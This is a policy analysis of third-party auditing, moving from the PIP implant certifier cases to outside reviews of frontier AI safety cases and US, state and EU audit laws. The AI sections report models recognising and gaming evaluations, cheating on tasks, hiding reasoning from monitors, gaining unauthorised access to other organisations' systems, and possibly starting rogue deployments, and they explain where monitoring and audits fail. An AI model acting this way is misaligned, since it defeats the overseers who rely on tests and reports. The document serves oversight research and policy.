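- In 2013 a commercial court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable. An appeal court cleared it in July 2015, and hundreds of women faced having to repay their damages, according to Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015).
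- In 2017 the European Union's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies have no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records. But they must take all necessary steps when there are signs that a device may break the rules. The Cour de cassation overturned the 2015 decision the following year.
- In February 2021 an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence held the company liable to 13,456 women. It rejected claims from 6,205 others who couldn't show that they had the certified model (Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021)). DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) reported an award of €3,000 each, about €40 million in all.
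- In May 2021 a Paris appeal court also found the company liable, but only for the period from September 2006 to April 2010, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin.

In May 2023 the Cour de cassation upheld the finding in the Aix case that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent, but quashed the damages. The appeal court had made the company liable from April 2001, before the fraud began, even though it found that the company's auditors should have noticed the discrepancy in November 2004. The case went to Lyon for a new decision on damages, but no ruling seems to have followed yet. According to Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, two further rulings in 2024 held that a certifier could be liable for failing to make inspections that might have exposed the defect.

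The courts found negligence, not a corrupt bargain with PIP, and negligence is harder to deter with back-checks. Suppose that a proper inspection costs the invented auditor $50,000 more than a superficial one, and that one client in ten has a violation. If he reports that all is well without looking, he saves the $50,000 and avoids the $150,000 that an honest adverse report would cost him, which is worth another $15,000 on average. His report is false only one time in ten, so the regulator would need to back-check 65% of reports to make a proper inspection worthwhile for him. If it also imposed the $1 million penalty for skipping the work, even when the client was compliant, a rate of 6.5% would be enough. Back-checkers should therefore examine what the auditor did as well as whether his conclusion was right.

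### Remedies when there are few auditors

Rotation is probably the weakest remedy. Gujarat already limited audit firms to three years in a row at the same plant, and their reports were still unreliable. An auditor in the last year with a client has less to lose by being honest, but still benefits from a reputation for leniency when looking for the next client. Each new auditor also has to learn the client's systems. Three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission supported compulsory rotation of financial auditors when Congress reformed the industry in 2002, but Congress didn't adopt it. Rotation changes even less if only three firms are qualified to audit an industry, because each can expect a lost client to return within a few years.

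A ban on selling consulting to audit clients is cheap to administer and directly addresses the conflict at Brumadinho. In the invented example, it would reduce the required back-check rate from 65% to 15%. US law already restricts the other services that financial auditors can sell to the companies they audit. But the ban doesn't remove the auditor's interest in keeping the audit fee, and it can reduce the supply of auditors. In a new field, most people who understand the technology may have worked for the firms that need auditing, or may prefer consulting because it pays better.

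If the regulator assigns auditors, the client can't threaten to dismiss them. Assigning them was easy in Gujarat, where 34 to 42 audit firms worked each year and more wanted to join the scheme than it needed. If only three firms are qualified and one has advised the client, the regulator has just two to choose from. It may also have to pick an auditor who knows the client's technology less well. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year where they need a long time to understand a client. This needn't compromise their independence, as long as the client has no say in whether they stay.

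Assigning auditors works better when fees are pooled, because a client that negotiates the price can still punish a thorough auditor by paying less. A flat fee suits a few hundred similar textile plants much better than a handful of very different companies, since a fee that covers a simple audit may pay for only half of a complicated one. The regulator would have to estimate the work for each client and charge accordingly, much as Britain's offshore regulator charges operators for its assessors' time. If four companies each supplied a quarter of the pool, each would also have more influence over its budget than any single factory in Gujarat.

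Back-checks are more affordable when there are fewer companies to audit. If six companies each needed a $300,000 audit, repeating every audit would cost $1.8 million a year, which a state could pay or recover from the companies. By contrast, back-checking a 15% sample of America's 11,510 registered chemical plants would mean more than 1,700 inspections. Sampling also makes little sense in a small market. If an auditor had three clients, each with a 15% chance of a back-check, there would be no back-checks of that auditor's work in about 61% of years, and the regulator would take a long time to learn whether the auditor was any good.

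The second team would be hard to find. Gujarat could use engineering colleges that would never compete with the auditors for clients. If only a few firms can do the work, they will end up checking one another. A firm may then go easy on a rival in the hope of the same treatment, or be harsh in the hope of taking its client. Using government staff would avoid this, but the government would have to recruit from the same small group of experts.

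Duflo and colleagues think concentrated markets can give auditors better incentives, because each auditor's reputation is worth more. They found some evidence that accurate auditors could charge higher prices even in Gujarat. But they add that recent American history suggests reputation isn't enough without oversight, even in very concentrated markets.

For an industry with few firms and few auditors, the best combination is probably a consulting ban, auditors whom the client can't dismiss, and a government team that repeats part of every audit. This still depends on the audit including work that a second team can repeat. Gujarat's colleges could take measurements in the same places as the auditor and compare the numbers. At Brumadinho, a second team could have recalculated the safety factor, but it would still have had to decide what minimum was acceptable.

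## What an outside review of an AI safety plan can establish

An outside team can repeat some of the work behind an AI developer's safety plan, such as a test of whether a model will help with a cyberattack. But it can't measure the risk of a catastrophe the way Gujarat's engineering colleges measured soot. Most of a developer's case for releasing a model is an argument based on test results, descriptions of safeguards and expert judgment, and the reviewer has to decide whether that argument is sound.

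### One promise, three checks

A safety plan might promise that specialists will spend 200 hours trying to make each new model help with a biological weapon, and that the company won't release the model if they succeed.

A compliance auditor checks whether the company did what its safety plan promised. If the plan promised work by biology specialists, she needs their timesheets and notes, the record of the release decision, and interviews with the people involved. She hardly needs to know any biology, provided the promise is specific. But Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" even for significant steps like pausing development.

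Someone assessing adequacy has to decide whether 200 hours is enough. A real attacker might spend months, or steal the weights and run the model without safeguards. The evidence includes studies of how attackers work, results from other companies and expert opinion, and competent assessors can disagree about all of it.

A tester can attack a model directly without relying on the company's paperwork, and a successful attack shows that the safeguards have a flaw, regardless of what the company has documented. If the attack fails, the tester has learned little about the company's other models, or about the same model after engineers connect it to a new tool.

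### How a reviewer works

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) is the fullest public account of a reviewer's work. METR, a non-profit, worked on the review from 20 August to 28 October.

Anthropic first set out its claim that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, in which a model acting on its own contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. It listed nine ways this could happen, such as a model poisoning the training data of future models. It then argued that Opus 4 was unreliable at highly complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while attempting them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

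This is essentially a safety case, like the ones British offshore operators write. According to Stelling and colleagues, AI safety cases typically argue that the model lacks a dangerous ability, that safeguards would prevent harm even if it had the ability, or that the model is unlikely to attempt harm. Each argument needs different evidence. To show that the model lacks an ability, testers must have tried hard to elicit it. To show that safeguards work, they should attack them as a hostile model would. To show that a model won't attempt harm, they need to know how it behaves when it doesn't expect anyone to check. This is probably the hardest of the three to show. As models improve, developers will be less able to rely on inability. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* makes eight numbered claims about misalignment, several with sub-claims, so a reviewer can challenge each one and see which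 conclusions depend on it.

Anthropic then gave METR an unredacted report, a draft review by one of Anthropic's own teams, and samples of test data. Anthropic also completed a checklist of assumptions that METR's judgment depended on, such as that nobody had trained the model to hide a dangerous ability.

METR wanted to compare those answers with the accounts of employees who hadn't seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers, but METR managed to interview only one. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but a single volunteer's account is mild reassurance at best.

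METR's follow-up questions were more productive. Models like Opus 4 write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this text for signs of bad intent. If training penalises suspicious reasoning, a model may learn to leave it out. Anthropic first said that this training pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated, found that it might not have been, and revised parts of its report. METR had to accept other answers without directly verifying them, including estimates of the increase in effective computing power that had gone into newer models.

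METR rated Anthropic's claims on how clearly the evidence was presented, how sound the reasoning was and whether METR agreed. It found no critical problems, which it defined as those that would make it significantly disagree with the main conclusion. An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant problems and 17 minor ones. The final version listed three significant and nine minor problems, partly because Anthropic had addressed many of the points. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but thought Anthropic had overstated how confidently it could rule out that the model recognised when it was being tested.

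### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al.) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade an audit by how much confidence outsiders can place in it.

| Level | Time and access | What auditors can find | What they can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a model, with and without some safeguards; a little internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in policies | Abilities that take skill to draw out; differences between documents and practice; deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
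| AAL-2, moderate | Months; some access to the model's internals; logs, safety cases, decision records and interviews across departments | Negligence; cherry-picked results; broken promises in the areas examined | Problems in areas nobody sampled; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Years; full access to models and training data; authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Collusion between several parties; compromised hardware or monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
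| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, tamper-evident logs and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, auditors mostly trust the company's statements. They might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, they repeat a sample of the company's own tests, check that it followed its release procedure, and confirm that the model they examined is the one customers use. Both levels can uncover mistakes, but neither is likely to expose deliberate deception by the company. At AAL-3, someone other than the company must pay the auditors. AAL-4 draws on arms control, and Brundage and colleagues think governments might need it to verify an AI agreement between the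 United States and China.

A January 2026 paper places the best current practice at AAL-1 and recommends that level as a minimum for frontier AI, with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. According to the paper, AAL-2 would be feasible by the middle of 2026 if companies invested in it. AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible, and might not be before 2027 even with heavy investment.

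Auditors need wide access because a sound finding about one system can mislead people about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. For example, an auditor who tested only OpenAI's commercial products in June 2026 would have missed the unreleased model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. An auditor can also miss settings changed after the audit, a danger that arises only when safe components work together, or a weakly protected copy of a well-protected product's weights.

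The scheme is still a proposal. Several of its authors work for organisations that would carry out the audits, including METR, whose sabotage review the paper counts among the first at AAL-1. The paper describes its cost estimates as very uncertain. The levels mainly measure access and effort. QinetiQ could have read the Nimrod reports properly but didn't, and a careless auditor with full access could make the same mistake.

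### What reviewers disagreed with in 2026

In February and March METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, also posed a very low risk of sabotage. METR asked more than two dozen questions and drew on its own tests. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) again accepted the conclusion but raised two main objections. One was that Opus 4.6 might have recognised Anthropic's alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The other was that Anthropic had little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do by itself.

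METR's own results added to its doubts. While measuring how long a task each model could complete, it found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated and five in which the previous model did, although the comparison wasn't rigorous. Anthropic revised its report, and METR dropped two significant and six minor objections. METR said it was confident partly because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

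METR was more critical in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research. METR (2026) agreed with the claim but considered Anthropic's evidence "inadequate to establish this". Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey in which 16 employees judged whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

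METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains what was wrong with the survey. The most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so all 16 employees could have chosen it while believing the chance was 40%. Five initially gave a less reassuring answer. Anthropic asked them to clarify, but did not ask those whose answers implied low risk. It then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR expected Anthropic to correct this.

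In these reviews, METR judged a case that Anthropic had written. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR wrote its own case, with access to the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It assessed whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small one, but couldn't make it very hard to shut down.

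The most revealing review so far came in November, after METR had spent about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and staff. Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for when AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), Anthropic's August report put the speed-up at "less than a factor of 2". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private data. Anthropic's statement was true, but few readers would have guessed how close the figure was to the threshold.

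METR's own best estimate for October was an acceleration by a factor of about two, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the threshold. The philosopher Toby Ord objected that part of the apparent acceleration was a one-off jump from a much larger training run, and that the factor was about 1.4 without it. Anthropic has since said in a filing for its stock-market listing that it has crossed the threshold, based partly on what it expects from its next models.

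### Promises to hold a review

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published in October, announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's and would publish its results. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and Accenture. In September, executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, had signed a White House document pledging to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

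A commitment to hire an outside evaluator and publish its report is a commitment about procedure. A company could keep it by hiring a good evaluator and publishing a damning report, and still release the model. A commitment about outcomes would specify how much risk is too much and what the company will do if a reviewer finds more than that.

Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal, and to be monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development, by the time it reaches its research threshold. An auditor could check whether it has done both. When Anthropic announced that it had crossed the threshold, however, it said only that it was evaluating the implications.

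### What 3,000 clean tests prove

Suppose a reviewer runs 3,000 independent tests for some dangerous behaviour and sees no failures. If the model fails each test with probability p, the chance of a clean record is

(1 − p)^3000

If a reviewer runs 3,000 independent tests and sees no failures, they can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 0.1%. A system with that failure rate would pass all 3,000 tests only about 5% of the time. Over 10 million uses, a 0.1% failure rate would still mean about 10,000 failures.

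The true number of failures could be zero, since 0.1% is only an upper bound on the failure rate. But to lower the bound to ten failures in 10 million uses, the reviewer would need 3 million tests without a failure.

The calculation also assumes that each test is independent. If the reviewer wrote 30 scenarios and reworded each one 100 times, and the model responds the same way to every rewording of a scenario, there are in effect only 30 tests. The upper bound is then about 10%.

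The tests must also resemble real use, but attackers change real use by searching for requests that make a model fail and sharing them. A model that fails on one request in a million could fail thousands of times a day once somebody posts that request online. Alex Mallen, a researcher at the safety non-profit Redwood Research, told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that results are meaningful outside the settings where researchers tested the model.

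Models may also behave differently when being tested. Suppose a model recognises nine tests in ten and always behaves well when it does. Only 300 of the 3,000 tests are informative, so the upper bound on its failure rate rises to 1%, or up to 100,000 failures in 10 million uses. OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra never attacked the surrounding security systems during its hacking tests is reassuring only if there were many tests and Astra behaved in them as it would in real use.

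There is some evidence that AI models behave differently depending on who appears to be using them. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026) describes experiments in which researchers at Transluce, a non-profit lab, gave models the same task but changed the user's apparent identity. The effects were small on average, but models tended to be more cautious with employees of AI labs. Older models sometimes mentioned in their written reasoning that they had recognised the user, but newer ones don't, so reviewers can no longer detect the problem that way.

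Tests are much better at refuting a safety claim than at confirming one. A single failure disproves a claim that a model never does something, but no number of passes can prove it. Experience after release provides more evidence, as it did when METR judged Opus 4.6, but a developer can't use it to decide whether to release a model. Nobody can wait for a large sample if the failure would be a catastrophe.

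### Too few reviewers and too little time

METR features in nearly all of these reviews, which suggests that few organisations can do the work. Its chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said it struggles to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team. By that standard, a handful of reviewers will leave much of a large developer unexamined.

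Reviewers also struggle to keep up with releases. By the time METR published its view of Opus 4.6 and automated research, Anthropic had a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review didn't cover. Brundage and colleagues warn that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They suggest reviewing slow-changing matters such as governance once or twice a year, holding an extra review after a major release or incident, and monitoring software settings continuously.

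Secrecy has become a larger problem as reviewers have gained access. In 2025 Anthropic made fairly small redactions to its own report, and METR thought them justified. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because publishing it could help other developers move faster. That worry is legitimate, since revealing the methods might speed up the race that Anthropic's chief executive wants to slow. But readers then have to trust METR's judgment on the most important points.

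Companies have also had some control over whether a review is published. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's March and May reviews. In October, it could also have vetoed *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes worked only from the company's internal report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic allowed all three reviews to be published, but the public might not know if it had blocked one.

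In the four-company assessment, nobody could veto the public report, but any company could have withdrawn without the public knowing. METR admits that it left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions. It also admits that its need for good relations with the companies influenced such decisions. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR, a non-profit, takes no payment for its assessments, though companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. Reviewers who work beside a company's staff every day may also grow reluctant to criticise them.

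Reviewers from METR and Redwood found flaws in OpenAI's monitoring system during a three-week pilot, but they published only a broad summary and had not verified the company's fixes, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

Defenders of such reviews can argue that even a limited one exposes false or poorly supported claims. METR's questions led Anthropic to correct its account of how it had trained Opus 4. They also revealed that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no", and that "less than a factor of 2" meant 1.97. METR did not need the access of an AAL-3 audit to learn this, and the public could not have learned it from Anthropic's reports.

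A review can uncover a failure that the company didn't know about. In July 2026 Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, its staff noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. It used Claude to review the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged, so an outside team could usefully recheck a sample of them with a different model or with people.

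## Who appoints the AI auditors and what their findings trigger

Anthropic chose METR as its reviewer and could have kept several of the reviews private. No American law in force yet requires an AI developer to have an outside review. Illinois will require one from 2028, and a bill in Congress would go further. California has begun to regulate AI auditors but doesn't require anyone to hire one. In nearly all of these schemes, the developer picks its own auditor. The schemes differ more in what the auditor must decide, who reads the report and whether anyone must act on it.

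### Illinois: a yearly compliance audit

Illinois was the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. From 1 January 2028, every large developer must hire an auditor each year to check whether it has complied with the law's rules on safety plans. Those rules require a developer to follow its own plan, so the auditor must check whether it did so as well as whether its documents meet the rules, but doesn't have to judge whether the plan's commitments were adequate.

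Under the independence rules, neither the developer nor the auditor can have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The developer can still replace an auditor it finds too strict. It isn't clear whether a large consulting contract, like the one TÜV SÜD had with Vale, would count as a financial interest. The auditor must also be competent, which includes having experience employing or hiring people who understand the safety of frontier models. An accounting firm could probably qualify by bringing in specialists.

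The engrossed text from the Illinois General Assembly gives the auditor a right to all the "materials" it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents. The text doesn't mention interviews with staff or access to the developer's computer systems. The developer can also insist that the auditor read sensitive documents on the developer's premises and take no notes.

The lead auditor signs a report that states whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any material departures and assesses the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and sends the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency-management agency. Under the engrossed text, officials who ask to see the report also get a redacted version, so the developer has some control over what its regulator can read.

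### California: a register of auditors and no duty to hire one

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote one of them, said the state couldn't expect the industry to "simply grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. But neither law requires developers to have an audit, so those in California can still assess themselves.

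Bauer-Kahan's law, AB 1405, regulates anyone who sells audits of compliance with California's AI laws. From 2029, these auditors must be on a state register. According to Mondaq, they can't evaluate their own earlier work or assign anyone who was responsible for the subject being audited at the client in the previous 12 months. They must keep their reports for ten years. The state can remove an auditor that breaks the rules from the register and refer it to the Attorney General.

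The other law, SB 813, adds a voluntary higher tier. The state's Government Operations Agency will recognise auditors with proven expertise as independent verification organisations, or IVOs. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an IVO can accept a market-rate fee from the company it assesses if the fee doesn't depend on the result. The agency must write procedures for suspending or removing an IVO, which must cover conflicts of interest, false statements and cybersecurity lapses.

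The legislature narrowed SB 813 before passing it. A California State Assembly analysis describes an earlier version that covered two kinds of audit, one of compliance with state law and one against an "advanced safety standard". The final law defines an audit as a check of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. A review like METR's, which assesses how dangerous a model is, might fall outside both laws.

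Newsom seems to have wanted more. On 18 September he issued Executive Order N-9-26, which moved the deadline for the IVO criteria from January 2028 to May 2027 and told the agency to open the auditor register during 2027. The order also asked for recommendations by 16 November 2026 on whether IVOs should verify developers' safety plans and risk assessments, and whether they should work on site at the companies. The recommendations were also to cover a government-verified "kill switch" for frontier models and a duty to report any loss of control. Compulsory verification would probably need a new law, since SB 813 expressly doesn't require it. Working on site would help only if the IVO's staff had the right expertise, which the inspectors in American meat plants generally lacked.

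Virginia is at an earlier stage. Its legislature passed HB 797, which told a state commission to study how Virginia could license independent verification organizations (IVOs). According to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, lawmakers will probably consider a licensing bill in early 2027 if the study goes to plan.

### The FRONTIER Act: one audit for promises, another for risk

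Two days after OpenAI identified itself as the source of the Hugging Face attack, a bipartisan group in Congress led by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). As introduced, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) has separate requirements for "large" and "very large" developers.

A developer would count as large if, over three years, it had spent at least $1 billion on AI development and taken in more than $50 million. This would cover well-funded start-ups that the state laws miss because their revenue is below $500 million a year. Large developers would need a yearly compliance audit on much the same terms as in Illinois, but the auditor would have an explicit right to question staff and examine systems. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for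 safety plans, so developers would have less freedom to write a weak plan and then fully comply with it.

A very large developer, with at least $10 billion of AI spending and more than $5 billion of revenue over the same period, would also have to hire an IVO licensed by the Under Secretary. The IVO would judge whether the developer's plan, governance, monitoring and safeguards were adequate. At least every six months, it would report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't withhold a bad report or negotiate over a draft for months, as companies have been able to do with METR.

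The developer would then have 14 days to tell the IVO how it planned to respond, and the IVO would have a week to give a signed opinion on whether the plan was adequate. If new information overturned a favourable finding, the IVO would have to report again within seven days.

The bill's test of adequacy is rather weak. Safeguards are adequate if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model will probably bring $100 billion of benefits and has a 1% chance of causing a $5 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss is $50 billion, so the model passes. A $10 million safeguard that halved the chance of catastrophe would save $25 billion on average, but the developer wouldn't need it to pass. Britain's offshore rules would require the safeguard, because its cost is tiny compared with the risk it removes. The IVO would also have to estimate a new model's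 benefits, and the company selling the model would supply much of the evidence. The Under Secretary could perhaps tighten the test by regulation.

### From a bad report to an order to stop

If an IVO decided that a model's safeguards were inadequate in a way that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", the bill would require it to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. The Secretary could also act without hearing from an IVO.

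The Secretary could first issue a provisional order, lasting up to 45 days, on a preliminary judgment. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too urgent. The developer could ask for a hearing within ten days, and the Secretary would then have 30 days to decide. If both sides used all their time, the decision would come on day 40, leaving five days to issue a final order before the provisional one lapsed. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after re-examining the facts.

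The penalties for violating an order would be much larger than those for breaking a safety plan, at up to $10 million per violation per day and up to ten years in prison for wilful violations. An order would also cover modified versions of the model and, unless it exempted them, later models trained largely on that model's outputs. A developer therefore couldn't escape the order by fine-tuning and renaming the model.

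This part of the bill answers an objection from Americans for Responsible Innovation that SB 53 gave officials no emergency powers. But it would also restrict the federal government, because no official, including the president, could use any other means to limit a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophe.

Below that level, the bill requires a developer to say what it will do about an IVO's recommendations but doesn't expressly require it to carry them out. A developer could apparently reply that it will do nothing, and then continue despite a critical opinion from the IVO. Its freedom to ignore recommendations would depend heavily on the rules the Under Secretary is supposed to write on when corrective action is mandatory. It would also depend on how broadly courts read "imminent". The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", which could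 cover a serious risk that exists now even if no disaster is near.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new term for AI. The companies promised four layers of checks:

- internal controls on their models;
- an internal team to make sure the controls work;
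- an outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board to receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for "self-policing" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord isn't legally binding. National Law Review points out that it sets no penalties, doesn't define who qualifies as independent and doesn't require companies to publish the auditors' reports. It also doesn't specify what a board committee must do if the auditor finds something serious.

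After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The auditors may therefore start work a month before the standards exist. This may not matter much, because they can spend that month learning how a company works. But if the companies write the standards and pay the auditors, a clean report may be only weak evidence that their controls are adequate.

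The accord has some value because it already covers all six companies, more than a year before Illinois's audits begin, and it brings safety reports to directors who might otherwise never see them. The text also says it may eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". That statement would make it harder for the signatories to argue later that outside audits are unworkable.

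### Europe: self-assessment for products, outside tests for the largest models

A company with a high-risk AI system, such as software for screening job applicants, will have to show that the system meets the AI Act's requirements before selling it in the European Union. Most companies will be able to do this conformity assessment themselves. Notified bodies, the private certifiers that also approve medical devices, will mainly assess some biometric systems and products that already need an outside certificate.

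General-purpose models with systemic risk don't go through this process. Developers that signed the EU's Code of Practice have instead agreed to have independent evaluators test these models. The developer picks the evaluators. It doesn't need them if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the developer has searched properly and found nobody qualified. Because so few evaluators are available, developers may be able to use the second exception fairly often.

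The developer sends the evaluation results to the EU's AI Office in its report on the model. The EU's rules are the only ones now in force that also let a regulator appoint an evaluator the developer didn't choose.

### A monitor that nobody installed

| Arrangement | Who selects and pays the auditor | What the auditor decides | Who sees the report | What follows a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
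| Illinois, from 2028 | Developer | Whether the developer followed the law and its own plan | Officials and the public, with redactions | The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million, or $3 million for a later violation |
| California | Developer, if it wants an audit | Whether the controls needed to comply with state law are in place | The developer, with no apparent duty to publish | The report lists remedies; the Attorney General can sue under SB 53 on learning of a violation |
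| FRONTIER Act, large developers | Developer | Whether the developer followed its plan | The public, with redactions; the Under Secretary apparently gets the full text | Up to $1 million a day, and a court order to comply |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | Developer, from a list of licensed IVOs | Whether the safeguards are adequate | The Under Secretary and the developer; the public, with redactions | The developer must respond within 14 days; the Secretary can suspend the model if the risk is imminent |
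| White House accord | Developer | Whether internal controls work as intended | A committee of the board | The committee is supposed to see that the company fixes the problem |
| European Union | Developer, though the AI Office can appoint its own experts | How dangerous the model is and how well its safeguards work | The AI Office | The AI Office can demand changes; the Commission can restrict the model or impose a fine |

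A hypothetical developer's safety plan promises a monitor that will shut down any AI agent that tries to leave its test environment, but the engineers never installed it. The failure is hidden because no agent has escaped yet.

In Illinois, the auditor might not discover that a developer never installed a monitor its safety plan promised. If she has a right only to documents, she may see a design for the monitor, a budget and a memo approving it. A good auditor would ask to see the monitor running and refuse to sign if the developer said no. If she discovers that it is missing, she reports a material departure from the plan. The developer might redact the details, arguing that they would help attackers, and the public might learn only that she found a cybersecurity problem. The Attorney General could seek a $1 million penalty, and perhaps a further one if the developer had said publicly that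 the monitor was working. The law provides for fines but doesn't mention ordering the developer to install the monitor.

In California the developer would probably not have hired an auditor. If it had, the auditor's report would have to describe the problem and a remedy, but neither law seems to require anyone to send the report to the state. The Attorney General might learn of it only from a whistleblower or during an investigation.

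Under the FRONTIER Act, the compliance auditor could inspect the test environment and ask the engineers about the monitor. The developer could be fined up to $1 million for each day the monitor was missing, or up to $200 million for 200 days. A court could also order the developer to comply. The developer might find it cheaper to remove its promise to use the monitor from its plan and publish a justification, if the Under Secretary's minimum requirements allowed that.

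An IVO would be more useful against that manoeuvre because it has to judge the safeguards themselves. It might reasonably conclude that the missing monitor doesn't matter for a model that can barely use a computer. But if the model were as capable as those that broke into Hugging Face, the IVO should report a serious weakness whether or not the plan still mentioned a monitor. The IVO could trigger an emergency order only if it also thought the model could contribute to a catastrophe, which the bill defines much as the state laws do.

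Under the White House accord, the auditor would report its findings to the company's board. Many boards would insist on installing the monitor, especially after what happened to OpenAI. But if a board decided that installing it would delay a profitable release, people outside the company might not hear about the findings.

The EU's outside evaluators would test the model but might never check whether a particular monitor existed. The AI Office could find out by demanding documents or sending its own experts, and it has strong powers to act on what it learns. But it would need a reason to look, and it would most likely start with the developer's own report.

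### Private verifiers, the government or an industry body

The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom, a non-profit that promotes this approach, as the source of the bill behind California's IVO law. The idea resembles the "regulatory markets" proposed by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Under their proposal, the government decides what outcome it wants and licenses private firms to check whether companies achieve it. The firms compete for clients, so they have a reason to develop quicker and cheaper tests. They can also pay technical experts more than most agencies can, and change their methods without waiting for a new regulation.

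The government could instead do the checking itself. A government team doesn't depend on a developer's fees, and it can see classified information about weapons and foreign hackers. Staffing needn't be as hard as it would be for the FAA, because only a handful of companies build frontier models. The government could charge these companies for the work, as Britain does with offshore platforms.

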